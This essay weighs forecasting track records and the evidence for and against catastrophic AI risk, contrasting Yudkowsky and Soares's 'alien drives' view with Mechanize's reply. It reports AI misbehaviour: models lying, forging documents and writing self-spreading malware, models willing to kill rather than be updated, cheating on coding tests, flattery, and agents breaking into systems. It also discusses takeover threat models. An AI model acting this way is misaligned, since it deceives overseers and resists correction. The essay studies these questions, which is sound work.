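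A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong complained that only the capability forecasts can be graded, because nobody can check a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. This is mostly right, but AI 2027 did make one relevant prediction, that models in ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless users prompted them. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, partly because of what users had typed. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* lists this as a possible counterexample. If it is one, the worried forecasters behind AI 2027 were too optimistic about how models would behave that year.

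A forecast can predict progress that is too fast and still be closer to the truth than its rivals. Checking this would require a scenario with similar dates and numbers from people who think AI will turn out fine, and nobody seems to have published one. Surveys are the nearest substitute, and their errors go in both directions. Respondents to a survey about 2025 overestimated the end-of-year score on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88 percent when the actual figure was 81, and underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

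Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. So on benchmarks where forecasters generally predicted scores that were too high, those expecting human-level AI soon probably overshot by more. People with short timelines are often also worried about catastrophe, but these are separate beliefs.

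Experts in a later survey erred in the other direction. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating benchmark progress. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. The experts' forecasts were still far too low, but only by a few problems.

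### Eight weeks of argument

Alexander suspected that many people in the 2022 tournament had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. The institute tested this in April and May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction from AI less than a 1 percent chance in the tournament, and 11 worried people, including AI safety researchers. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended or approved the worried participants.

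The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent 31. They read, argued online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view, which both groups learned to do well. But the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100 moved only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

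Participants also looked for cruxes, events that would resolve by about 2030 and change their minds. They and the institute came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the 33 best. The researchers ranked these by how much each should be expected to change people's estimates, counting both the size of the change and the chance of the event. In one illustration, a worried person starts at 25 percent and gives an event a 20 percent chance. If it happens, they drop to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, they rise to 29.7 percent. The weighted average must still be 25 percent, because someone who expects to end up lower should lower their estimate now.

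The best crux the two groups shared was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The lack of one would reassure the worried group, because AI would have progressed for years without these abilities. The July attack on Hugging Face is relevant mainly to acquiring resources. On average, though, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair from the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5 percent.

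Apart from this question, the worried participants' best cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Evidence that persuaded one group would often not have persuaded the other. Each group also said it would learn a lot if its own peers changed their minds. AI's economic effects and its progress on many capabilities, though often debated, were weak cruxes for both groups.

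The small effect is partly due to arithmetic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't consistently expect, with more than 10 percent probability, that their estimate will ever rise above 1 percent. To move from 0.12 to 20 percent, a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, and no single event before 2030 is likely to provide it. The researchers also didn't ask what people would think if several of the events happened together.

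Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about what the stalemate between worried and unworried forecasters meant. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favors the other side by default. Another agreed, but replied that an argument that can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records is probably a bad one, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The failure to persuade should count as some evidence against the argument. But superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within two years, and in one of their main projects the average question stayed open for 214 days. History is a much better guide over such short periods than over several decades.

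### What a good record would be worth

Both groups in the discussion expected very capable AI. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90 percent, and the worried group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. If a catastrophe requires such AI, dividing each group's median probability of catastrophe by its median for such AI gives a crude estimate of the chance of catastrophe once it exists. That estimate is about 23 percent for the worried group and 0.13 percent for the sceptics, a roughly 170-fold difference, so the groups disagree mainly about what such AI would do.

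A good record of forecasting AI capabilities doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting catastrophe. Worried and unworried forecasters disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, and benchmark forecasts do bear on that. But they also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A person can predict every benchmark correctly without knowing anything special about those questions.

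A forecast of capabilities can be good in one part and bad in another. Another reader of the *AI 2027* grading quoted Alexander's review of researcher Ajeya Cotra's model of when AI would transform the world. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that better algorithms would add 30 percent a year, and on Alexander's account they added 200 percent, which was enough to make her date wrong. Epoch AI notes that people can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because some think benchmarks are weak evidence of when it will. Lifland and the company Mechanize differ in this way.

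Better sampling would help a little. The worried participants in the 2023 discussion were there because they were worried, and in the wider field, fear of AI is one reason people become experts on its risks. So if experts both worry more and forecast AI better, their knowledge of AI may explain their forecasts while something else explains their worry. To separate the effects of knowledge from those of worry, researchers would have to compare worried and unworried people who know equally much about AI.

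No resolved question has been about the catastrophe itself, and a few more years without one would provide little evidence about which group is right. Suppose the worried group's 20 percent were spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100. The chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would then be only about 2 percent, so surviving until 2030 would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.98 for the worried group against the sceptics. Someone who had initially thought each group equally likely to be right would then give the sceptics a 50.5 percent chance.

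The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent, so the result will favor the experts by a factor of nine if it happens, and the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 if it doesn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending short-term track records to long-range questions as an open problem. The Forecasting Research Institute also leaves open how far a group that turns out to be right about AI in 2030 should be trusted about the risk by 2100.

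## Whether the theory of catastrophe has made any predictions

Forecasters can predict AI progress without a theory of how capable minds work, but the most confident pessimists have one, so it is fair to ask what it has predicted. Ngo asked Yudkowsky this in September 2021, and they ended up arguing about whether it was the right question. Barnett and two colleagues returned to the question in 2025, after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, and concluded that the theory only explains results after the fact.

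### Expected utility

Ngo was asking about expected utility theory, which describes how a consistent agent chooses what to do. The agent gives each possible outcome a number for how much it values that outcome (its utility). For each action it could take, it also gives each outcome a probability. It then picks the action with the highest total:

expected utility of an action = sum of (probability × utility) over all outcomes

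Suppose a courier values an on-time delivery at 10, a late one at 0 and a crash at −100. A slow route delivers on time 60 percent of the time and never leads to a crash, so its expected utility is 6. A fast route delivers on time 95 percent of the time and leads to a crash the other 5 percent, so its expected utility is 9.5 − 5, or 4.5, and the courier should take the slow route.

Agents with inconsistent preferences can lose money and gain nothing in return. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea will pay a penny to swap tea for juice, another to swap juice for coffee, and a third to swap coffee for tea. They end up with the tea they started with and are three pence poorer.

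Yudkowsky thinks any mind that solves many hard problems will roughly fit this theory, even if it never does the calculations. He calls the underlying pattern consequentialism, or navigating a path through time to a destination. Like Omohundro's chess robot, a system that steers towards an outcome has a reason to remove obstacles. He told Ngo that his prediction of catastrophe came from nothing more exotic than this.

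Ngo asked whether successful predictions in economics were important evidence for the theory. Yudkowsky said the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, because humans, whom evolution had shaped to run around the savanna, also went to the moon. When Ngo said he was asking about successful predictions, Yudkowsky replied that there aren't many, because people have usually already reached the theory's conclusions by shallower reasoning. His example was evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Yudkowsky thinks sceptics who say everybody knew this have forgotten that animals might just as easily have wanted to roll down hills.

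Yudkowsky predicted that if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will give weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and multiply the two when it decides how to use limited resources. Ngo answered that he wanted predictions that had already succeeded. Yudkowsky then predicted that people will want some things more than others, and will do what they think is likely to get them those things.

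Ngo objected that people easily fall for a theory that fits the known facts beautifully, and overestimate how much those facts support it. He thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. He also found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for things nobody can yet check had revealed nothing new about things people can check. Yudkowsky said there are only two major examples to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that people who refuse to draw conclusions from them rely on unstated theories instead. Ngo thought the theory's failure to predict anything new about either example was worse because there were only two.

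In another of Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversations, Yudkowsky used this standard himself when he credited Amodei's forecast about scaling.

### Mathematics and metaphor

Commenting on the published conversation, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was confusing claims about the world, such as Newton's theory of gravity, with mathematics, such as probability theory. Astronomers used Newton's theory to predict that Neptune existed, but nobody expects probability theory to yield such a prediction. Yudkowsky thought Ngo should ask how anyone knows that real minds come close to the mathematical abstraction, instead of asking for proof that the abstraction is powerful.

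Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense outside special cases. Expected utility is well defined for a gambler with a list of bets, but it might be only a suggestive metaphor when applied to an AI in the real world, as if someone used fluid dynamics to explain the economy because money flows. Ngo said he couldn't tell what really followed from Yudkowsky's theory, or from reflexivity, the investor George Soros's theory of markets. He wanted advance predictions because, like bets, they show whether a theory limits what its author expects.

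The commenter dxu defended Yudkowsky by arguing that some theories are so well supported by their internal logic that a lack of advance predictions hardly matters. In dxu's example, someone who understands why energy is conserved can no longer imagine a world like ours where it isn't. Ngo answered that believers in many grand theories feel this way, including people who think AI is the next stage of capitalism. He didn't object to Yudkowsky trusting his own intuitions, but said that outsiders who don't share them need other evidence.

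Ngo seems right about this. Yudkowsky can defend the mathematics without observations, but the claim that training will produce AI systems that closely fit it is a claim about the world. Another commenter suggested counting the successes of reinforcement learning, in which engineers build agents that maximise expected reward. Solomon would probably accept this, because she counts practical control as a success. But these agents show only that people can build agents on this principle, and the pessimists' argument also requires that AI systems develop dangerous long-term aims that nobody gave them.

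Yudkowsky said he had lowered his confidence because of the lack of predictions. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and shouldn't walk on as confidently as if he had a map. Yet when Ngo asked how likely it was that some unforeseen development would save humanity, Yudkowsky said less than 10 percent, partly because he thought people were too unprepared to take advantage of one. A theory that uncertain doesn't seem enough to support a figure that low, though he has other reasons for it.

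Yudkowsky's earlier theory of recursive self-improvement is a precedent. Ngo pointed out that AI had become powerful without it. Yudkowsky agreed that he had missed a more boring route, in which developers get results by using thousands of chips on a problem. He didn't think this refuted the theory, which he said was about how AI would improve after it had become quite capable. Ngo concluded that a theory can be correct and still matter less than its author expects, because things happen another way. He thought that if someone had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, Yudkowsky should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to the danger. Another such surprise could make consequentialism less important too.

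### A prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, who thought Yudkowsky was onto something important, offered the kind of prediction Ngo had asked for. A bacterium needs energy, amino acids and other resources, and it can often turn one into another and back. Wentworth predicted that at any given time one could assign each resource a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction that turns more valuable resources into less valuable ones.

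Suppose that turning A into B uses one unit of energy E, and turning B back into A costs nothing. Writing v for value, the first reaction is worthwhile only if

v(B) ≥ v(A) + v(E)

and the second only if

v(A) ≥ v(B)

Both can be true only if v(E) is zero or less, which would mean energy is worthless to the cell, so the cell should not run both reactions at once. The same reasoning applies to loops of dozens of reactions, where a computer can check whether any set of values fits everything the cell is doing.

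Wentworth said he hadn't seen any experimental results on this prediction, so it is a proper advance prediction. Biochemists already knew that cells usually shut down one of two opposing pathways, so the prediction is most at risk of being wrong about the longer loops. Wentworth also predicted, in less detail, that the value an organism puts on stored resources such as fat should be a weighted average of their worth in the different environments it might face, with consistent weights.

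Wentworth allowed for exceptions. A cell might burn energy to keep some substance at a steady level, or to react quickly. If biologists found a cell that seemed to be wasting resources, he would expect them to discover a hidden use for the waste, much as Lakatos's astronomer expects a hidden cause when a planet strays from its predicted path. One reader worried that this left the theory no way to fail. Wentworth replied that if biologists looked and found no hidden use, it would be a very big strike against the theory.

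Ngo called the example very useful and wanted more like it. But even if it succeeds, it should hardly change estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because an optimist can accept that evolution made bacteria efficient. Wentworth himself distinguishes being efficient from pursuing a goal, and thinks a system can have either without much of the other.

### Six signs of alien drives

Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence from existing AI systems in an online appendix to their book, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* They think AI systems have "alien drives", which nobody intended and which produce helpful behaviour only under ordinary conditions. A system that truly wanted to help would behave the same way under those conditions, so they look for differences in unusual cases. They list six:

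1. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware. In the final version, extreme acts such as blackmail were rare and hard to bring about, though more common than in earlier models.
2. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic devised, nine out of ten models, from several companies, were willing to kill a person to avoid an update, or at least acted as if they were.
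3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
4. Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself MechaHitler.
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots encouraged some users' delusions, and some cases ended in psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this is just what their theory predicts, and that it contrasts sharply with the view that it's easy to make AI nice. They put particular weight on the delusions. A chatbot will explain, if asked, that feeding someone's delusions is harmful, but may still feed them hours into a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the chatbot might have lost track of what it knows, and that nobody can tell whether it has. They also mention harmless oddities, such as a Claude model that kept walling Minecraft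 players into a small box to protect them.

The online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that good behaviour is weak evidence of what drives an AI. A chatbot may sound friendly, for example, because a company trained it to. The material also describes an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and any of these would get the barn painted. On this account, the differences are likely to matter once the AI is smarter or has more control over its surroundings.

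### The reply from Mechanize

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that all six lines of evidence support the opposite conclusion. The three work at the AI company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in AI development continuing. They think a theory of "human drives" explains the list better because, they say, everything on it is human behaviour: Hitler was a person, and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail.

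They add that such behaviour is rare. Most chatbots, like most people, aren't wildly antisemitic. Millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and hardly anyone catches it plotting to kill everybody, although they say such plotting is what the theory would most naturally predict. They dismiss strange behaviour from jailbroken models because nobody has shown that a superintelligence would operate among people feeding it hostile inputs.

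Their main complaint is that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easy it would be to make them friendly, and then said that their theory had always been compatible with both. Lakatos made much the same complaint about research programmes whose supporters only ever explain failures afterwards. The complaint is partly unfair here, because MIRI had distinguished understanding human values from acting on them years before GPT-4.

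They also consider a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, and most of the possible reasons for sharing them may not be generous, but nobody should believe in the plot without specific evidence. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who point out that most goals that would make an AI act nice would lead to bad outcomes if it pursued them hard. The number of such goals matters less than which ones training tends to produce. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about people, and the two sides disagree about whether AI systems have motives like ours.

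The essay gives a reason to think they do. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every weight in a network. Barnett and colleagues think this makes training more like a human upbringing than like evolution. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will predictably grow up to condemn it too.

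### Replies to the essay

A LessWrong writer called S.K. answered the essay point by point. On upbringing, S.K. replied that many people raised to condemn sex outside marriage have it anyway.

S.K. thinks at least one AI drive is plainly alien. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which got users to post messages about it on Reddit, and some Claude models have shown a similar fascination. Grok became MechaHitler after an xAI employee added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and S.K. says no hostile user tricked it into doing so. Very few people would respond to that instruction by playing Hitler.

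S.K. also says that existing models don't plot against humanity because they could neither survive without people nor take over, so they would gain nothing by trying. In another online discussion, a defender of the book said it would be fair to criticise an argument for doom that predicted obvious sociopathy in every model of Claude's size. Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict this. They wrote that it would be unsurprising if chatbots trained to be friendly acted friendly in conditions like those of their training, so Barnett and colleagues are wrong about what the theory most naturally predicts.

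In a December 2025 talk based on his essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, doubted the premise that AI drives are alien. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have made them want it, whereas a language model already has concepts like honesty when its training as an assistant begins. He still finds alien drives plausible, partly because the models are so odd. For example, one OpenAI model's notes on whether to cheat were full of phrases like "disclaim marinade".

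Carlsmith's main objection is that alien drives wouldn't be enough to cause a catastrophe. Image classifiers are alien in that someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that the program labels it a school bus while people still see a gorilla, yet they do reasonably well on most new pictures. A pessimist also has to show that the AI will be strange in the situations that matter, and in a way that makes it seek power. Carlsmith's essay argues that developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, because this leaves more room for error than aiming for AI whose long-term goals people would be happy to see it pursue to the limit.

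### One standard for both

Carlsmith complained that some people treat every failure of alignment as evidence and ignore the successes. Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a journalist in 2023. If that made these people more worried, the many later chatbots that did nothing similar should have made them less worried.

Arithmetic supports him. Suppose someone gives the alien-drives theory a probability of 20 percent and is 90 percent sure that the next year will bring another alarming incident. If an incident would raise their probability to 21 percent, a year without one must lower it to 11 percent, because the average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, has to be 20 percent. Someone who says a quiet year wouldn't change their probability therefore can't count an incident as evidence for the theory.

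Yudkowsky and Soares are vulnerable to this objection. Their theory allows for good behaviour in ordinary conditions and strange behaviour in unusual ones, so it seems to rule out only a model that stays reasonable however unusual the situation. Yudkowsky has weakened even that prediction. S.K. quotes him as saying there is "a decent chance" that companies will get AI-induced psychosis under control, with patches that push the weirdness further out of sight. If the theory is consistent with the patches working or failing, neither result can be a success for it.

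The theory of human drives is no more testable as Barnett and colleagues state it. They call a behaviour human if people have done it, and people have done nearly everything, including murder and founding cults. Models also learn from human-written text, so their misbehaviour would often look human even if their underlying drives weren't. The villains that appear in emergent misalignment fit the human theory better, but it seems nobody used that theory to predict them.

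Barnett and colleagues did commit themselves on one point when they wrote in November 2025 that the most plausible future risks were those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. The attack on Hugging Face eight months later was largely reward hacking, so it fits what they wrote. But pessimists also expected more reward hacking, and nothing in the essay suggested that it might involve hundreds of agents breaking into another company.

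Carlsmith said the picture of alien motives most naturally suggests that a model will at some point realise it doesn't want what people want and plan a takeover for that reason. He thought models were nearly capable enough to do this, and that the lack of any such case so far was evidence against the picture. He said he would change his mind if one appeared in the following six months. More than nine months later, the clearest candidate is the summer's attacks, but METR found that the agents at Hugging Face mostly wanted to pass a test. S.K.'s explanation is that models don't attempt takeovers because they can't yet win. If so, the absence of attempts is weaker evidence against alien motives, and attempts should start once models think they could succeed.

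Human drives might not be safe either. S.K. says that aligning an AI with human drives could be as hard as stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who accepts genetically enhanced humans, as Yudkowsky does, should also accept an AI that is morally similar to humans. S.K. replies that one enhanced human couldn't kill everyone and rebuild civilisation without winning over others, and that AI systems could win each other over more easily. Carlsmith, who is much less pessimistic, wouldn't trust a human with unlimited power either.

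### What would tell them apart

Three kinds of observation could separate alien drives from human ones in systems that already exist.

One test would be to let new models run for days with no task, choosing what to read, make or talk about. If their drives are human, they should mostly drift towards things that people enjoy. Models with alien drives should drift towards things that hardly anyone would choose, as the AI in the barn story might seek out bright colours. The fascination with spirals hints at the second result, but people already know about it, so both sides would have to make predictions about models that haven't come out yet and agree on judges who don't know whether a person or a model made each choice.

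Another question is whether models give in to the same temptations as people. A team could write 200 situations in which cheating or lying would pay off, then measure how often people and models give in to each. If the theory of human drives is right, the situations that tempt many people should also tempt models. If the alien theory is right, the two rates should be only loosely related, and models should sometimes cheat or lie where almost nobody would. The situations would have to look like real work, since a model that recognises a situation as fiction may just act out the expected role.

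The third is how behaviour in unusual situations changes as models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange behaviour in these situations to matter more as AI gets smarter. To test this, outsiders could write new, equally difficult situations after each generation of model is finished, so that the company couldn't have patched them. If strange behaviour fell almost to zero over several generations while the models became far more capable, Yudkowsky and Soares could no longer say that companies had merely hidden it. If it became more common or more harmful, Barnett and colleagues would have to explain why repeated testing and correction had stopped working.

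## Whether success can be counted for systems not yet built

Tests on existing models could show whether their drives are human or alien, but pessimists and optimists disagree mainly about AI that nobody has built. Both must extrapolate from the behavior of present systems to that of much more capable ones. Optimists infer that training that works on a chatbot will keep working, while pessimists infer that a company whose models cheat on tests will have far worse trouble with a superintelligence.

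In *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky argues that predicting the future will be like the past also requires a theory, although people sometimes treat this inference by optimists as purely empirical. In his dialogue, a spokesman for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated says that everyone who invested got back 144 percent of their money after two years, and that only somebody with elaborate theories about the owner's secret motives could expect anything different. An epistemologist replies that these payments fit both an honest fund growing at 20 percent a year and a fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money, so any forecast needs a theory about which it is. The spokesman then boasts that his forecast is easier to refute. The epistemologist answers that "this coin always lands heads" is also easier to refute than "this coin is fair", but that this is no reason to believe it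 about a coin you find in the street.

Yudkowsky is right that both sides need a theory, and his dialogue shows that optimists and pessimists must each argue for their extrapolations. But his example makes choosing between theories look easier than it is for AI, because people have already seen many frauds of this kind and know how they end. No one has watched many AI systems become powerful and recorded how often they turned on their makers.

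### Three ways to apply the standards

One position is that standards of empirical success don't apply here, since both hypotheses are about systems nobody has observed. *Foom & Doom 1* comes close to this. It says that if humans were like current AIs, they could do some of the work of running a company, but angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and hold the project together. It also says that future AI won't need such help and probably won't be a language model. If so, the behaviour of language models may be weak evidence about it.

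Anyone who takes this position can't cite reward hacking as evidence for pessimism or chatbots that follow instructions as evidence for optimism. Under Solomon's rule, neither hypothesis would have any empirical success, so neither would deserve a share of research effort. Funders could still support work on present models, but the rule would give them no reason to fund research on catastrophe until one had started. That seems a good reason not to use her rule alone when the observation that would decide between the hypotheses might be a catastrophe that kills the observers.

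Barnett and colleagues take another position, that the standards apply to each side's general theory, which must succeed with present systems too. They say it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they want a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems. On this view, Solomon's rule supports both sides, since each has some success with present systems.

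When part of a theory passes a test, the untested parts can seem to be supported too. Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. The return of Halley's comet made it more probable that Newton's laws were true, and also more probable that Newton's laws were true and there was life on Mars, even though it was no evidence about life on Mars.

Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 50 percent chance that training produces unintended goals in advanced AI, and a 40 percent chance that such goals would lead to catastrophe. The whole hypothesis then has a probability of 20 percent. If experiments raise the first figure to 80 percent, the whole rises to 32 percent, but the chance that unintended goals would lead to catastrophe is still 40 percent. Optimists can also mistake evidence for one part of a hypothesis for evidence for the rest, by treating "training makes chatbots helpful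 and will make superintelligence safe" as one claim.

A third position avoids this by applying the standards only to component claims and leaving the extrapolation step to be argued separately. Kraus's review in Lawfare divides the case for doom into three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Experiments on present models bear mostly on the first question. Solomon's rule would then support research on unintended goals and research on steering models, because both have successes. Work on the extrapolation step would get no support because neither side has successes there, even though the two sides disagree most about that step.

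Some pessimists think the components matter less than this suggests. Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, says the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book would hold even if more than 95 percent of the book's specific arguments were wrong, because people must solve many hard, independent problems at once. If there were ten such problems and people had an 80 percent chance of solving each, they would have about an 11 percent chance of solving all ten. That figure assumes the problems are independent. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which they aren't, because people make one trustworthy AI that can replace human researchers and that AI solves the remaining problems. If solving the first problem did solve the others, the chance would be 80 percent.

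The third position seems best because it doesn't count success with chatbots as success with superintelligence. But the extrapolation can be tested in smaller steps, since each new generation of models shows whether the methods that worked on the last one still work. A researcher could predict how well a method will carry over to a model trained with ten times the computing power, and then earn or lose credit when somebody trains it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the last step will be different, no matter how many of the smaller ones succeed.

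### Before and after

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes AI that is too weak to kill everyone or resist correction from later AI that could kill everyone if it preferred to. It argues that developers can test their methods safely only on the weak systems, but that the methods have to work on the strong ones without a single failed attempt. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* contrasts this with normal engineering, which relies on a balance of theory and experiment.

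Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin* calls this the "first critical try". He thinks alignment is possible and may even have simple solutions, but that people will have to make their one attempt with fragile methods, before they find those solutions. He compares this to the history of neural networks, most of which used a fragile mathematical function called the sigmoid for decades, until researchers found that a far simpler one worked much better.

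Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator. Making him mock dictator of a town first would be a poor test of whether he would abuse his power, because the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up. His good conduct there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could instead trick an AI into believing that it could take over, but this would work only on an AI too dull to see through the trick. Being told that you have a weapon is also different from building one and understanding it in detail. To predict how an AI that really could take over would behave from how the fooled AI behaved, developers would need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody has tested one.

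They also imagine aliens who will give Earth great wealth if it completes a delivery to another star, and will destroy Earth if it fails. In this scenario, scientists have just discovered Newton's mechanics, which has passed a thousand tests. The delivery would still fail, because Newton's theory breaks down near the speed of light. The only warnings would be small anomalies, such as the drift in Mercury's orbit.

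This shows that you can't tell from a long record of success where a theory stops working, but not that superintelligence lies beyond that point for today's alignment methods. Newton's theory also held when it was extended from falling objects to comets, and a slow enough delivery would have arrived. The same caution applies to pessimists, since Yudkowsky bases his own theory of capable minds on humans and natural selection and extends it to something very unlike either.

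Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no sharp line between before and after. They place Microsoft in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily take over the world. They expect AI to pass through this middle range too, which would let people observe and correct problems. Similarly, they say that many generations of genetic engineering for intelligence could produce humans able to defeat everyone else, but people would have had many chances to notice what was going wrong. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that we should expect such stages in AI because it's easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself.

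Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, replied more fully in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the discussion under it. His version has many generations of Bobs. They start with short coding tasks, then do the work of interns and managers, and perhaps one becomes a real mayor and another runs a province. He finds it very unlikely that all of them would seem perfectly helpful until the day they could rule the world. If people fail, he thinks they will have "had many shots and missed them all".

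A defender of the book replied that even if progress is gradual, methods that work where people can learn from failures must still work where "failure kills the observer". This is correct, and Barnett and colleagues don't fully answer it. However gradual the progress, some system will be the first that could take over, and nobody will have tested a system with that ability before. But as another commenter pointed out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change in conditions doesn't by itself tell you how likely the methods are to fail.

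How closely the last safe test resembles the first dangerous system depends partly on what the AI waits for before acting. One commenter imagined an AI that acts when it estimates its chance of taking over at 23 percent. Its estimate rises by one percentage point a day, so its abilities grow smoothly but its behaviour doesn't change for 22 days. A cautious company might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points. It would then act on day 18, when its real chance was 18 percent, and if the company stopped it, researchers could study a genuine attempt. The commenter didn't know what should happen next.

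Another commenter described alignment as a repeated game that people can lose only once. For example, if each new generation of superintelligence has a 2 percent chance of being fatally misaligned, the chance of surviving ten generations is about 82 percent, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 36 percent. If the risk starts at 2 percent but halves with each generation, the total risk never reaches 4 percent. The optimists' case therefore depends on alignment improving faster than the danger grows, and having many intermediate stages helps only if people learn enough from each.

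The stages may also be short. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the researcher Tom Davidson predicted about three years between AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. Progress like this is continuous but still dangerously fast.

Kokotajlo, who wrote *AI 2027*, told Barak what evidence would matter to him. He did not expect an AI to be caught and shut down after it had schemed against the company that made it and either taken over its datacenter or won its leaders' trust. If he had expected such incidents before the first successful takeover, especially repeated ones, he would have thought people would get several chances to learn how to control AI of that strength.

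In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to one of its research clusters. This is closer to what Barak expected than to what Kokotajlo expected, but it doesn't clearly meet Kokotajlo's description, because one cluster isn't a whole datacenter and the agents' motives are still unclear. If further investigation showed that the agents had been working against OpenAI, the incident would be alarming evidence about training, but somewhat reassuring evidence that failures come early enough to study.

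### How much present behaviour tells us

The before-and-after argument is a reason to give present behaviour less weight. To illustrate how much less with invented numbers, suppose good behaviour today has a probability of 0.9 if future AI will be safe and 0.3 if it will be catastrophic. Observing good behaviour would then favour safety by a likelihood ratio of 3, lowering the probability of catastrophe from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

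Now suppose present behaviour has only a 0.2 probability of being informative about future systems, whichever hypothesis is true. If it isn't informative, good behaviour has a probability of 0.6 under either hypothesis.

if future AI will be safe: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

if future AI will be catastrophic: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54

The ratio falls to 0.66 / 0.54, or about 1.2, which lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 20 to about 17 percent. If present behaviour had a 50 percent chance of being informative, the ratio would be about 1.7.

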